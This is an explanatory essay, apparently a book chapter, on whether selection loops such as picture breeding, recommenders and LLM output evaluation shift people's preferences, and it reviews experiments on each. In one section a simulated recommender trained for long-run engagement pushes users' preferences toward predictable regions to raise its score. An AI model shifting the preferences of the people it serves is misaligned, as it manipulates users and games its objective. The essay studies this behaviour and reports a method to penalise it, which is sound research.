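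When a model does the selecting, researchers can make a comparison that isn't possible with a person. They can show the final favourite to a fresh copy of the model, which gives then(F), and to the copy that has just bred it, which gives now(F). If both copies judge it against the same set of other pictures, any consistent difference comes from what happened during the search. Earle and colleagues don't report this comparison, but it would be an easy way to test whether a selection loop can shift a model's judgement within a session.

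Giving the model a memory of the whole session brought the variety score back up to 0.60, but that version's instructions also asked it to explain how its published picture was new, and this request may have had more effect than the extra memory. Unlike people, who take their experience from one session to the next, the model began each session as a fresh copy, so any preferences it had developed could carry over only through the pictures in the archive.

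Earle and colleagues also gave the model personality descriptions, each of which stayed the same for a whole session. One told it to look for the dry red of terracotta clay. With 1,000 descriptions to draw from, the variety score rose from 0.61 to 0.67, close to the human archive's score, although 10 to 20% of the pictures were noisy patterns that were hard to interpret. So an archive can become more varied when selectors with different fixed preferences take turns. Changes in individual selectors' preferences may have contributed to Picbreeder's variety, but they aren't necessary to explain it.

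Human searches moved between less similar subjects than model searches did. The published ancestors of one human-bred image of a car include a face, an eye and a frog. A car image bred by the model came from an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. People seem to have been more willing to abandon one subject for another, but different people may have made those changes.

### Breeding a face from memory

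Witnesses to crimes can use the same method to make a *facial composite*, a picture of a suspect. Secretan and colleagues list police face sketching among the practical uses of interactive evolution. With later systems such as EvoFIT and EFIT-V, a witness picks the faces that look most like the person they saw, and the program breeds new faces from them.

The witness is trying to match a real face, so if police later find the culprit, anyone can compare the composite with that face. If the witness grows more satisfied with successive composites while people who know the culprit see no improvement in the likeness, the witness's judgement has probably moved towards the candidates. Nobody can check a book jacket this way, because there is no correct jacket to compare it with.

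A witness might also have trouble recognising the culprit after looking at many similar faces. Psychologists test this by asking some people to make a composite, then asking everyone to find the real face in a line-up. Some experiments have found harm and others have found none. Even when fewer of the people who made a composite pick the right face, their memory may not have changed, because making a composite could also make them more reluctant to pick anyone. Including some line-ups without the culprit helps to separate these explanations, since more cautious witnesses should also make fewer false identifications.

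A change in memory is different from a change in preference. Throughout the process, the witness wants a likeness of the person they saw. If the candidates alter the witness's memory of that person, the witness may start picking different faces without any change in what they want or which faces they find attractive. The designer has no original to misremember, but her liking for red can still change. An experiment could measure both effects by asking people to rate the same set of faces before and after they breed a face, scoring each for how closely it matches the one they saw and how much they like it.

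## Reading the evidence from recommender systems

Controlled experiments are easier to find for recommenders than for picture breeding. The clearest results come from experiments that changed the rating people saw beside an item. It is much harder to find out how a service affects people's taste when it changes which items they see.

### Changing the number beside an item

Many services predict how much someone will like an item, show them the prediction, and later ask for their own rating. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues tested whether the prediction affects the rating by asking people to rate films they had already rated. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) reports that people who saw no prediction gave much the same ratings as before. When people saw a prediction deliberately set one point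 above or below their earlier rating, their new ratings tended to move in the same direction. Random variation between ratings can't explain this, because it wouldn't tend to move ratings toward the prediction.

These people were remembering films they had seen some time ago, so they may have used the number to fill gaps in their memory. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius and colleagues tested whether a number also affects how people rate something they have just seen for the first time. In the first of three experiments, 206 people watched at least 20 minutes of the same episode of a little-known television comedy, then rated it from one to five stars. Most of them also saw a message giving the rating a recommender expected from them, which was either 1.5 or 4.5 stars. The researchers had made up both numbers and assigned them at random.

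People who saw the high number before watching gave the episode 3.48 stars on average, and those who saw the low one gave it 2.78. A control group that saw no number gave it 3.22. The effect was about as large when people saw the number only after watching (3.43 against 2.88), so the number probably didn't change how much they enjoyed the episode. Adomavicius and colleagues think it influences people while they decide on a rating.

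The source of the number mattered too. When the message described the recommender as being in early development, the averages were 3.08 and 2.83, a difference that could easily be chance. People seem to have treated the number partly as evidence about what they would like. In this respect, the number differed from the social security digits in Ariely and colleagues' experiment, which affected prices although they were obviously irrelevant.

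The second experiment used a real recommender with 197 new participants. Each watched an episode of an unfamiliar show that the recommender expected them to rate between 2.5 and 3.5 stars. Some saw the actual prediction, some saw it raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and some saw no number. Relative to the actual predictions, people who saw a raised number gave ratings 0.52 stars higher than those who saw a lowered one. Seeing the actual prediction had almost the same effect as seeing no number.

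In the third experiment, 61 people rated 50 jokes without predictions, then 40 more with predictions, 30 of which the researchers had altered. On average, ratings moved by 0.35 stars for every star of alteration. Some people were much more suggestible than others. The correlation between the alteration and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87.

An effect like this makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose the designer would give a pattern 3 stars without seeing a prediction, but the program shows her a prediction of 4. If this influences her as much as the altered predictions influenced the people rating jokes, she will give the pattern 3.35 stars. The program's error will then appear to be 0.65 stars instead of 1, and the program will use the 3.35 to make its next predictions. *Recommender Systems, Ground Truth, and Preference Pollution* (2022)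 calls this unintended link between recommendations and later ratings "preference pollution".

The bias is hard to remove once people have given their ratings. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) reports that attempts to correct the ratings by calculation were very problematic, probably because the effect varies so much between people and items. Some ways of displaying predictions reduced the bias as people gave their ratings, so prevention seems more promising than correction. The simplest way to prevent the bias is to hide any predicted score until the selector has given her own.

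### Paying more for a song

Adomavicius and colleagues found a similar effect on what people would pay, in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* (2018). They ran three experiments with a total of 169 students, according to the researchers' account on a blog by Low (2018). In the first, students named the most they would pay for various songs, some of which had a rating of one to five stars. The students believed that a recommender had based these ratings on their tastes, but the researchers had assigned the stars at random. Students could listen to a sample of any song before naming a price.

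The random stars affected the prices even after the researchers accounted for students' preferences and demographics. According to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School, each extra star raised the price by 10 to 15%. If those increases compound, a student would pay 46 to 75% more for a song with five stars than for the same song with one.

A student who is willing to pay more for a song doesn't necessarily enjoy it more. If she isn't sure how much she likes it, she might reasonably take five stars as a sign that it will grow on her. She might also have little idea how much money the song is worth to her, as with the keyboard in the social security experiment.

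Ratings don't always have this effect. In another experiment, people bought songs with real money and could explore them for as long as they wanted first. Star ratings, download counts and recommendations had no influence on what they bought. When the researchers made exploring the songs slightly more cumbersome, a few songs took a larger share of the sales. The researchers concluded that people had started taking shortcuts. This gives some hope for picture breeding, where a selector can see a candidate at a glance and has less need for shortcuts. But the people who rated the television comedy had also seen what they were rating, and a number still influenced their ratings. Perhaps such numbers influence people less when they are spending money than when they are only clicking on a star.

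None of these experiments shows a selector's taste moving towards the kind of thing she has been looking at. People saw a number that gave them information, true or false, about one item. The designer's dense red patterns have no numbers beside them, so any effect on her comes from seeing and choosing them repeatedly. Experiments with recommendation lists support this distinction, because adding predicted ratings to the items biased people's own ratings, while a plain list didn't seem to. The displayed-rating experiments also measured people's answers soon after they saw the number. To detect preference drift, the researchers would have needed to ask again later, without the number.

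### Changing which items people see

If a music service starts recommending more jazz, its users will probably play more jazz. Their taste need not have changed, since jazz is now what they find when they open the app. To show a change in taste, researchers would have to assign recommendations at random and later ask people to judge the same music away from the service. Field experiments usually randomize the recommendations but measure what people play, watch or buy.

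In a field experiment on Spotify, reported in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Holtz and colleagues gave some users podcast recommendations based on the music they listened to, and gave others the podcasts most popular with people of similar age and background. The personalised recommendations increased podcast listening by about 29% and made each person's choice of podcasts about 12% less varied. Consumption could change this much without any change in taste, because people who find more of what they already like don't need to look as widely.

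*The Economics of Recommender Systems* describes a field experiment on why people follow recommendations. It took place on MovieLens, a website where people rate films and get recommendations in return. The researchers randomly chose which films the site would recommend to each user, so they could compare recommended and unrecommended films for the same person. A recommendation might lead someone to watch a western because she hadn't known it existed, or because she now expects it to be good. To help separate these two effects, the researchers also asked users what they expected of films they hadn't watched.

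Neither effect is a change in taste. If the western is as good as she expected, she has found a film that suits her existing taste. Her gain in satisfaction then belongs in the first bracket of the equation that splits up such gains. Her taste has changed only if watching the recommended westerns makes her like some other western more than she would have before. An experiment could test this by asking people to rate the same trailers before and after several months of randomly assigned recommendations.

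Researchers have come closer to this kind of test with political attitudes, and most of the results are null. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues cut the amount of content from politically like-minded sources that 23,377 Facebook users saw by about a third during the 2020 US election campaign. In surveys, they detected no effect on any of the eight measures of political attitudes they had chosen in advance. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues replaced users' usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with feeds that showed the newest posts first for three months. Users spent much less time on both platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in how polarised they were.

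In those experiments, people mostly received whatever the platform showed them. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a selection loop. In four experiments, nearly 9,000 people chose among real YouTube videos on a custom-built site, which then recommended more. The researchers made some recommendations politically balanced and others heavily slanted. The slanted ones had only limited effects on people's opinions about policy.

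These results are evidence that a few hours or months of different recommendations will not reliably change what people think. They are weaker evidence about pictures, because most adults have heard political arguments for years from friends, family and the news, whereas the designer may never have thought about dense red patterns until her search. A small average effect could also hide larger changes in a few people.

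Cutting's lecture-course study is closer in subject, because it changed what people saw and then measured their taste. Students stopped favouring the most reproduced Impressionist paintings after seeing the rarer ones more often. But the lecturer chose the paintings, so the students' preferences had no influence on what they saw next. An experiment that combined this study's measure of taste with the video site's recommendations would be much more informative about selection loops than either study alone.

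### Learning from logs how preferences move

A company that runs a recommender can't easily experiment on its users' tastes for years before choosing which version to release. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose using records of past users to predict how a recommender would shift preferences. Their method represents a user's preferences as a list of numbers, u, and each item as a list of the same length, x. The item's value to the user is u · x, found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. If the user's preferences change, the same item can become more or less valuable to them.

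A company logs what each user saw and chose, but it has no record of the user's preferences, u. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a neural network to predict a user's next choice. The network first estimates the user's current preferences from their history. A fixed formula then converts those preferences and the list of available items into the probability that the user will choose each item. In their version, the chance of choosing an item rises exponentially with its value. During training, the network learns to estimate preferences that make the user's actual choices likely, and so it also learns how preferences tend to change after particular sequences of items.

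The trained network can then simulate how a user's preferences might change under a recommender that no real user has tried. The network estimates the user's preferences, the new recommender produces a list, and the program draws a likely choice from it. The program adds this choice to the history and repeats the cycle. Many such runs give a range of preferences that the user might end up with. The prediction is more reliable if the original log comes from a variety of recommenders, because otherwise the new one may lead users into situations that the log doesn't cover.

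A prediction of where preferences will go doesn't establish whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining a bad shift and instead name two kinds of preferences that they are willing to treat as safe. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is what they call "natural" preferences, meaning those the user would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random. They measure how far a recommender moves someone from either of these with

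D = sum over all choices of [u(now) · x − u(safe) · x]

This measures how much more the user values the chosen items under their current preferences than they would under the safe ones. If the safe preferences are the initial ones, each term in the sum is now(X) − then(X) for one chosen item. The second bracket in the designer's gain in satisfaction is the same difference, but for the final favourite only.

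The last step is to train a recommender to avoid such shifts. An ordinary recommender is trained to maximize engagement, Carroll and colleagues' term for the items' value under users' current preferences. Theirs is trained to maximize the average of engagement, the items' value under the initial preferences, and their value under the natural preferences. This average equals engagement minus a third of D for each safe baseline, so the recommender is rewarded less for items that users value only because their preferences have moved.

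### Scores with and without the penalty

Carroll and colleagues tested the method entirely on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They compared recommenders that considered only the next choice with recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards a high total score over many choices. The table gives average total scores over 1,000 simulated histories. For these results, the recommenders were trained directly on the simulated users rather than on preferences estimated from logs.

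| Recommender | Value under current preferences | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run total, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next choice only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run total, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Judged by user satisfaction alone, the long-run recommender without a penalty was the best of the four, at 7.49, but the items its users chose were worth almost nothing under their initial preferences. The recommender had concentrated users in a part of the preference space where their choices were more predictable, which made high engagement easier to achieve.

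With the penalty, the same kind of recommender scored 6.21 under the initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which a company would notice. They trained the penalised recommender to maximise the sum, so the rise in that sum from 6.33 to 16.05 is less impressive than it looks. The separate columns are more informative because they show how much current satisfaction fell and how much better the items suited the earlier preferences.

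In practice, a company would have to train and judge its recommender with the network's estimates. Carroll and colleagues also tested this, using 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, 7,500 of them for training. A penalised recommender trained this way had a true sum of 15.52, close to the 16.05 above, and an unpenalised one had 3.36. The network ranked the two correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised one's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, which made that recommender look considerably safer than it was. A company could use such estimates to compare two recommenders, but it shouldn't rely on them to decide whether either is safe enough.

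The results also depend on how the simulated users behave. At each step, they adjust their preferences towards ones that the expected recommendations will satisfy better, while still giving some weight to their current preferences. Carroll and colleagues took this rule from an economic theory of how people choose what to like. They then made users more predictable in some parts of the preference space, so that a recommender would gain by moving users there. They acknowledge that not every real setting will offer this gain and that real users may change in more complicated ways. The table is therefore evidence that the method can detect and reduce a shift when there is one, but not that real recommenders cause such shifts.

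Treating the random recommender as natural is also debatable. In the simulation, it also moved people's preferences, roughly in the opposite direction from the other recommenders. If most items in a catalogue are loud, a random selection will be mostly loud, and people may get used to it. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare against someone who could consider every item and fully control how their own preferences develop, but nobody can collect data from such a person. They also don't want a recommender that tries to keep people's preferences fixed. D doesn't measure whether a particular change is welcome, which is an ethical question.

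### When someone selects on purpose

The designer can't use most of this method, because it needs thousands of histories and she has one, of perhaps 15 picks. A network trained on other people could predict how selectors usually change, but, as the chatbot ratings in PRISM illustrated, a few sessions provide very little evidence of how one person differs from the rest. The network's fixed formula would also be a problem, because it assumes that people pick what they value most. A selector may pick a dull pattern in the hope of better offspring, as the participant who "encouraged" the software design program did.

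She can still apply the same measure by hand, using her baseline ratings of patterns like her favourite instead of the network's estimate of her initial preferences. She could also look through a few hundred random patterns from the generator to see whether its general style changes her taste without any selection, though it would be better for someone similar who hasn't done the search to do this. As with the random recommender, however, these patterns would reflect whatever the generator produces most often.

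The two kinds of loop also differ in what drives the shift, because a recommender trained for long-run engagement can be rewarded for changing people, while a generator that mutates pictures at random can't. Picture breeding is closer to the recommender that optimized only for the next choice. That recommender wasn't designed to change anyone, yet the items its simulated users chose were worth 5.71 under their current preferences and 1.99 under their initial ones. The designer's picks in picture breeding have much the same effect, since each pick fills the next screen with pictures close to what she currently likes. How far her taste can shift depends on how it and the candidates change together, which other mathematical models describe.

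Knowing how the candidates were produced may protect the designer from one influence. People gave less weight to a predicted rating when they thought the recommender was unfinished. The designer knows that the program made her patterns by random changes, so she has little reason to treat a screen full of red as expert advice about her taste. But she also knows that she chose the parents, and the experiment with invisible holiday destinations suggests that believing she chose something can make her like it more. She has good reason to see the red patterns as the result of her choices, whereas someone who plays whatever a music service puts on next may hardly think of it as a choice.

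## Reading the evidence from people who judge generative models' outputs

People who build software on language models do work similar to the designer's. They read a batch of outputs, mark the good ones, revise the model's instructions, and read another batch. Unlike the designer, they often have to write down their standards so that a program can apply them to thousands of outputs that nobody will read. Any change in those standards along the way is then visible in the written versions.

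### Where the idea of criteria drift came from

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* after watching nine people judge a language model's outputs. All nine had built language-model software before and volunteered in response to a Twitter post. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and described each in a sentence. The participants had up to 40 minutes to create automatic checks for these answers with a tool called EvalGen. It suggests criteria, turns them into code or into instructions for another language model, and keeps the versions that best match the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades.

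Participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but grading led them to revise those criteria. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two people began by failing any answer that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to pass those in which most of the entries were proper nouns. Another participant couldn't decide whether an answer should list "Nike" if the tweet contained only the hashtag #Nike, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

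Not all of these changes are preference drift. Someone who adds a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake may have disliked such mistakes all along, like Parmee's house-hunting family, who had never had to weigh a guest bedroom against a location. Relaxing the rule about proper nouns is closer to drift, because the same answer X would fail early in the session and pass later, so now(X) is higher than then(X) in the notation used for the designer. But those two participants may have given up hope of getting perfect answers without liking imperfect ones any more than before.

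Grades can also hide a change in a person's standard. One participant twice gave an answer a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. Those grades make the participant's standard look steadier than it was.

Shankar and colleagues argue that nobody can fully settle their criteria before seeing outputs. They also doubt that more time would have helped, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this to courts, which never quite finish working out a legal standard because new cases keep coming. Nine people in sessions of about an hour are weak support for such a general claim, and the researchers didn't have participants grade a fixed set of answers again afterwards. Their observations are good evidence that people revise their stated standards while judging, but they don't show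 how far the underlying preferences move or whether the revisions last.

### Learning about the task or fitting the examples

A person's standards might change because the outputs taught her something that applies to outputs in general, or because she fitted her standards to the few outputs she saw, which machine-learning researchers would call overfitting. For example, if a designer saw only one batch and the best pattern in it was red, she might write "must be red" when she actually liked the strong contrast.

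*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had received help from such professionals. Each participant read three requests to a language model, such as one for advice on eating with Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer before seeing any answers. They then read three answers to each request and added or refined criteria.

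Before reading any answers, the dietitians wrote mostly about nutrition, sometimes with exact limits on ingredients such as added sugar. None wrote criteria about visual formatting or how easy the answer was to understand. After reading the answers, they wrote an average of 1.4 criteria each about formatting and 4.2 about ease of understanding. Some of the new criteria closely matched what they had just read. For example, after reading an answer that opened by calling a product a poor choice for the user, one dietitian asked for answers to state right away whether a product was ideal. The teachers, the clients and pupils, and five language models that did the same task also wrote criteria based on features of the answers.

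People also objected to some of what they saw. One dietitian wanted answers to leave out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, and she added the paleo diet and carb cycling to her list after reading an answer that recommended them. She probably had the same standard as before and had just found two more diets that it ruled out. The language models, by contrast, did not add criteria about missing or faulty content.

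Szymanski and colleagues ask whether they were seeing criteria drift or overfitting. They suggest that people who update their beliefs from the same evidence tend to move in the same direction, which would explain why the groups' criteria became more alike. But everyone read the same three answers to each request, so the experiment can't show how much the criteria depended on those particular answers. A different experiment could give half the dietitians answers that open with a verdict and the other half answers that end with one. If each half then asked for the order it had seen, the dietitians would have been fitting their standards to the examples. If both halves wanted the verdict first, they would more likely have discovered a preference they already had.

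The experiment also lacked a group that revised its criteria without reading any answers. People who reread a list usually think of something to add, so the dietitians might have added criteria about formatting anyway. A drop in the number of criteria on a topic doesn't mean that people stopped caring about it, because the researchers counted only new and refined criteria in the second stage, and participants had no need to repeat what they had already written.

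Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *EvalAssist*, studied 15 practitioners refining criteria for a language model that acted as a judge. The practitioners made their criteria more specific or more general, switched to a different judging model, and sometimes changed their own judgements. Agreement between person and program at the end of such a session could therefore come from changes to the criteria or the model, or from changes in the person's judgements. The researchers recommend showing people a variety of tasks so that they don't make their criteria too specific.

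### One idea rated twice

Asking people to judge the same thing again is a more direct test than comparing lists of criteria. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University to rate seven research ideas on each of two occasions, usually a few weeks apart. A language model had generated six of the ideas, and the seventh, a control, came from a published paper close to the participant's field. The control was the same both times, but participants didn't know that an idea would be repeated. All the ideas were written in the same format so the control would not stand out. Participants scored each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10.

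The control idea's overall score rose by an average of 0.44 points (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), so the data are consistent with a rise of a full point, no change or a slight fall. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with eight ways of handling unusual responses, including keeping them all. The average rise was always between 0.31 and 0.48 points, but it was statistically significant in only one analysis, which left out three people. The eight analyses used only four different samples, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

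Individual scores moved far more than the average. The test-retest reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave their control idea the same score both times. Roughly speaking, 59% of the variation in scores came from lasting differences in how participants rated their control ideas, and the rest came from changes between the two occasions. Zhang and colleagues estimate the typical error in a single score at 1.585 points. The difference between two scores contains two such errors, so to be reasonably sure that one person's rating has really changed, the change must be larger than

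1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

The designer's ratings had an assumed error of only about 1 point, so her threshold was under 3 points. A researcher who rated an idea 4 out of 10 one month and 8 the next would not have clearly changed their mind.

Moderate reliability isn't evidence of preference drift either. Suppose half the participants came to like their control idea more, half came to like it less, and both changes lasted. The average would hardly move, and the scores would look unreliable. But the same would happen if opinions stayed fixed and scores varied randomly around them. A third rating would help distinguish the two, because only a lasting change would carry over to it. Zhang and colleagues checked whether scores rose more after longer gaps and found no clear sign of it, but that check would miss people moving in opposite directions.

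They also estimated how much each of the eight qualities counted towards the overall scores. How well an idea applied to the problem and how clearly it was written counted most, while breaking with established thinking hardly counted at all. None of these weights changed significantly between the two occasions, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the structure of people's judgements stayed stable. However, the smallest p-value for a change in a weight was 0.071, even after correction for the number of tests, while the p-value for the rise in the control's score was 0.121. If anything, the evidence that the weights changed is stronger than the evidence that the scores did, so it's hard to see why only the scores should count as drifting. The weights are also group averages, so individual changes could have cancelled out.

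Before each round, participants stated how important each quality was to them. Zhang and colleagues combined these weights with each person's ratings of the control idea's eight qualities, and the result predicted the idea's overall score well. This looks more encouraging than the PRISM data, in which stated priorities barely helped predict people's preferences. But someone who rates an idea as original, clear and effective will probably give it a high overall score whatever weights they stated.

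### Did the AI's ideas improve?

The study also included one iteration of a selection loop. The language model generated 100 ideas for each participant, and an automatic judge with preset weights picked six for the first round. Zhang and colleagues then adjusted the judge to match scores people gave in that round, and had it pick six from the same 100 for the second round. On average, nearly three of those six had also been picked in the first round.

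The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, which a developer would normally take as a sign that the adjustment had worked. Participants might also have become more generous, so Zhang and colleagues subtracted each person's change in score for the control idea from their change for the AI ideas. Relative to the control idea, scores for the AI ideas fell by 0.16 points.

This is a sensible way to estimate how much participants would have liked the second-round ideas in the first round, which is the equivalent of the designer's then(F). It assumes that their standards for AI ideas and for the published idea shifted by the same amount.

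But the corrected result is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45. That interval includes both zero and the original gain of 0.29 points, so the gain may have persisted undetected, although Zhang and colleagues claim it disappeared. The correction probably added much of the uncertainty, because each person rated only one control idea per round, whereas they rated six AI ideas, so some of the errors in those ratings cancelled out. The interval for the control's change is 1.13 points wide, compared with 1.22 for the corrected gain. When Zhang and colleagues left out the AI ideas that appeared in both rounds, the raw gain was 0.57 points and the corrected gain was 0.12, which was also not clearly different from zero.

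Results from a smaller group of 24 people suggest that subtracting 0.44 points may have been too much. They rated the same seven ideas in both rounds, and the scores they gave rose by an average of only 0.13 points (95% interval −0.24 to 0.51). If participants' standards in the main study shifted by that amount, the AI ideas would have improved by about 0.16 points instead of getting worse. This is only a rough check, because the smaller group included no faculty members and may have differed in other ways.

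Zhang and colleagues' data indicate that researchers often give the same early-stage idea quite different scores a few weeks apart. This is a narrower claim than the one in their title, that scientific judgement drifts over time. Because scores vary this much, a generator tuned to one round of ratings will learn some noise, and one unchanged item per person is too few to show how much of an apparent improvement is real.

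### Judgements after seeing generated faces

People may also pick up a generator's own bias. Glickman and Sharot (2025) studied this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In one experiment, people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They leaned slightly towards sad, and a program trained on their answers leaned further that way. New participants who saw the program's answers while doing the task shifted towards sad too. People who saw other people's answers did not pick up the bias in the same way.

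Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments is closer to picture breeding. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and most of the people in the pictures were white men. Participants looked at faces of men and women from several ethnic groups and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager, both before and after seeing such pictures. They chose white men more often afterwards. A comparison group that saw abstract fractal patterns instead showed no such increase.

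This study is better evidence of a shift than any of the Picbreeder records because it measured choices before and after and had a comparison group. But participants chose who was likely to have a certain job, not whose face they liked. They may have treated the pictures as evidence about real financial managers, much as people treated a recommender's made-up rating as evidence about a television comedy. They also had no influence over which pictures they saw, so they weren't in a selection loop.

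A change in belief could still affect a search. Suppose an art director is breeding a portrait of a banker for an advertisement. If the generator mostly draws white men, she may come to think bankers look like that and pick more of them, which would fill the next screen with similar faces. Her choices would then have shifted even if she still found the same faces attractive.

### A month of talking to AI

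Two large randomised trials measured how much people wanted AI company before and after a month of repeated contact with a language model. The studies of picture breeding did not measure what people wanted both before and after exposure. However, wanting AI company is different from preferring some candidates over others, and participants in the trials did not select among outputs to shape the next ones.

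In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers changed the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager to build a relationship, and assigned people to them at random.

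After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. This resembles both halves of the exposure curve, in which people get used to something unappealing and grow bored with something they liked immediately.

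Yet people who had talked to the warm versions ended the month more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100 after adjusting for their initial answers. Among 1,506 other people who had only one conversation, the model's warmth had no detectable effect on this interest a month later.

Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between *liking*, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and *wanting*, the drive to seek it again. They classify 23% of participants as wanting the AI more over the month while liking it less. They measured wanting only once a week, by asking how sad people felt when conversations ended, so many of these individual trends could be noise. Similarly, if the designer comes back every evening to breed more red patterns, she wants to continue but may be enjoying the patterns less each time, so her ratings and her clicks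 could move in opposite directions.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether experience with AI changes whom people choose to talk to. In two experiments, people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

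This effect can't be explained by people coming to like what they had chosen, because it also appeared among people who had not received the partner they asked for. After talking to the chatbot, people also thought AI could offer more emotional support than they had believed before, so part of the change probably came from learning what a chatbot could do.

Shi and colleagues then ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person a type of topic. At the start and the end, people said whether they would choose AI to discuss personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human. Overall, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9% and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%, though the change depended heavily on the topic.

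| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose AI, start to end | Would choose a human, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Anything the person liked | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

Shi and colleagues don't describe a group that went without AI, so the overall rise might partly reflect other events that month. The differences between topics are stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned topics at random and adjusted for people's initial preferences. However, people reported their own preferences as the month of conversations ended, and nobody checked whom they turned to afterwards or whether the change lasted.

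Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT daily, but people who discussed only non-personal topics became no more likely to choose it for personal issues. Mere exposure therefore doesn't explain the change well. It seems more likely that people learned how the chatbot responds to personal problems and found they wanted more of it. The designer's preference for dense red patterns might likewise depend less on how many she has seen than on what she has noticed about them, such as how well they stand out on a book jacket.

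## Working out where the loop will settle

Suppose the designer's taste moves a little towards dense red patterns whenever she sees a batch of them. How far it moves over a whole search also depends on the program, because a program that quickly finds what she already likes gives her little to adapt to. A small model with made-up numbers illustrates how the speed at which her taste changes combines with the speed at which the program learns it.

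### Meeting partway

Imagine that the patterns differ in only one way, on a scale from 0 (dense and red) to 10 (pale and sparse). Let s be the designer's ideal point on this scale and x the average of the patterns on her screen. In each generation, her choices move x a fraction a of the way towards s. Meanwhile, looking and choosing move s a fraction b of the way towards x:

new x = x + a(s − x)

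new s = s + b(x − s)

She starts with an ideal of 10, but the first batch averages 0. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the first three generations go like this:

| Generation | Candidates' average, x | Selector's ideal, s | Gap | a·s + b·x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 3 |
| 3 | 5.88 | 8.04 | 2.16 | 3 |

The last column never changes, because in each generation b·x rises by ab(s − x) and a·s falls by the same amount. The gap shrinks by 40% each time, so x and s end up at the same point, m. There, a·s + b·x equals (a + b)m, and it must still equal its starting value. Writing s₀ and x₀ for the starting values,

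m = (a·s₀ + b·x₀)/(a + b) = (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0)/0.4 = 7.5

The patterns have moved three quarters of the original distance toward the designer's taste, and her taste has moved the remaining quarter toward them. Suppose she scores a pattern 10 if it matches her ideal, and takes off one point for each unit of distance from it. Her score rises from 0 for the first batch to 10 for the final pattern. With her original taste, she would have given the final pattern 7.5, so 7.5 points of the gain came from better patterns and 2.5 from the change in her taste.

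She ends up fully satisfied whatever b is. They would meet at 10 if b were 0, and at 5 if b were 0.3. Even if a were 0, so that the program ignored her choices, her ideal would slowly move to 0 and she would be just as satisfied there.

The meeting point depends only on the ratio of a to b. If the program made smaller changes, with a at 0.1, the meeting point would fall from 7.5 to 5, because her taste would have longer to adapt. Most of her shift happens early, because the first batches are furthest from her taste. By generation 3 she has moved 1.96 of the eventual 2.5 points. If the patterns bored her instead, b would be negative, and at −0.1 the two would meet at 15, well beyond her original ideal.

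### A biased generator

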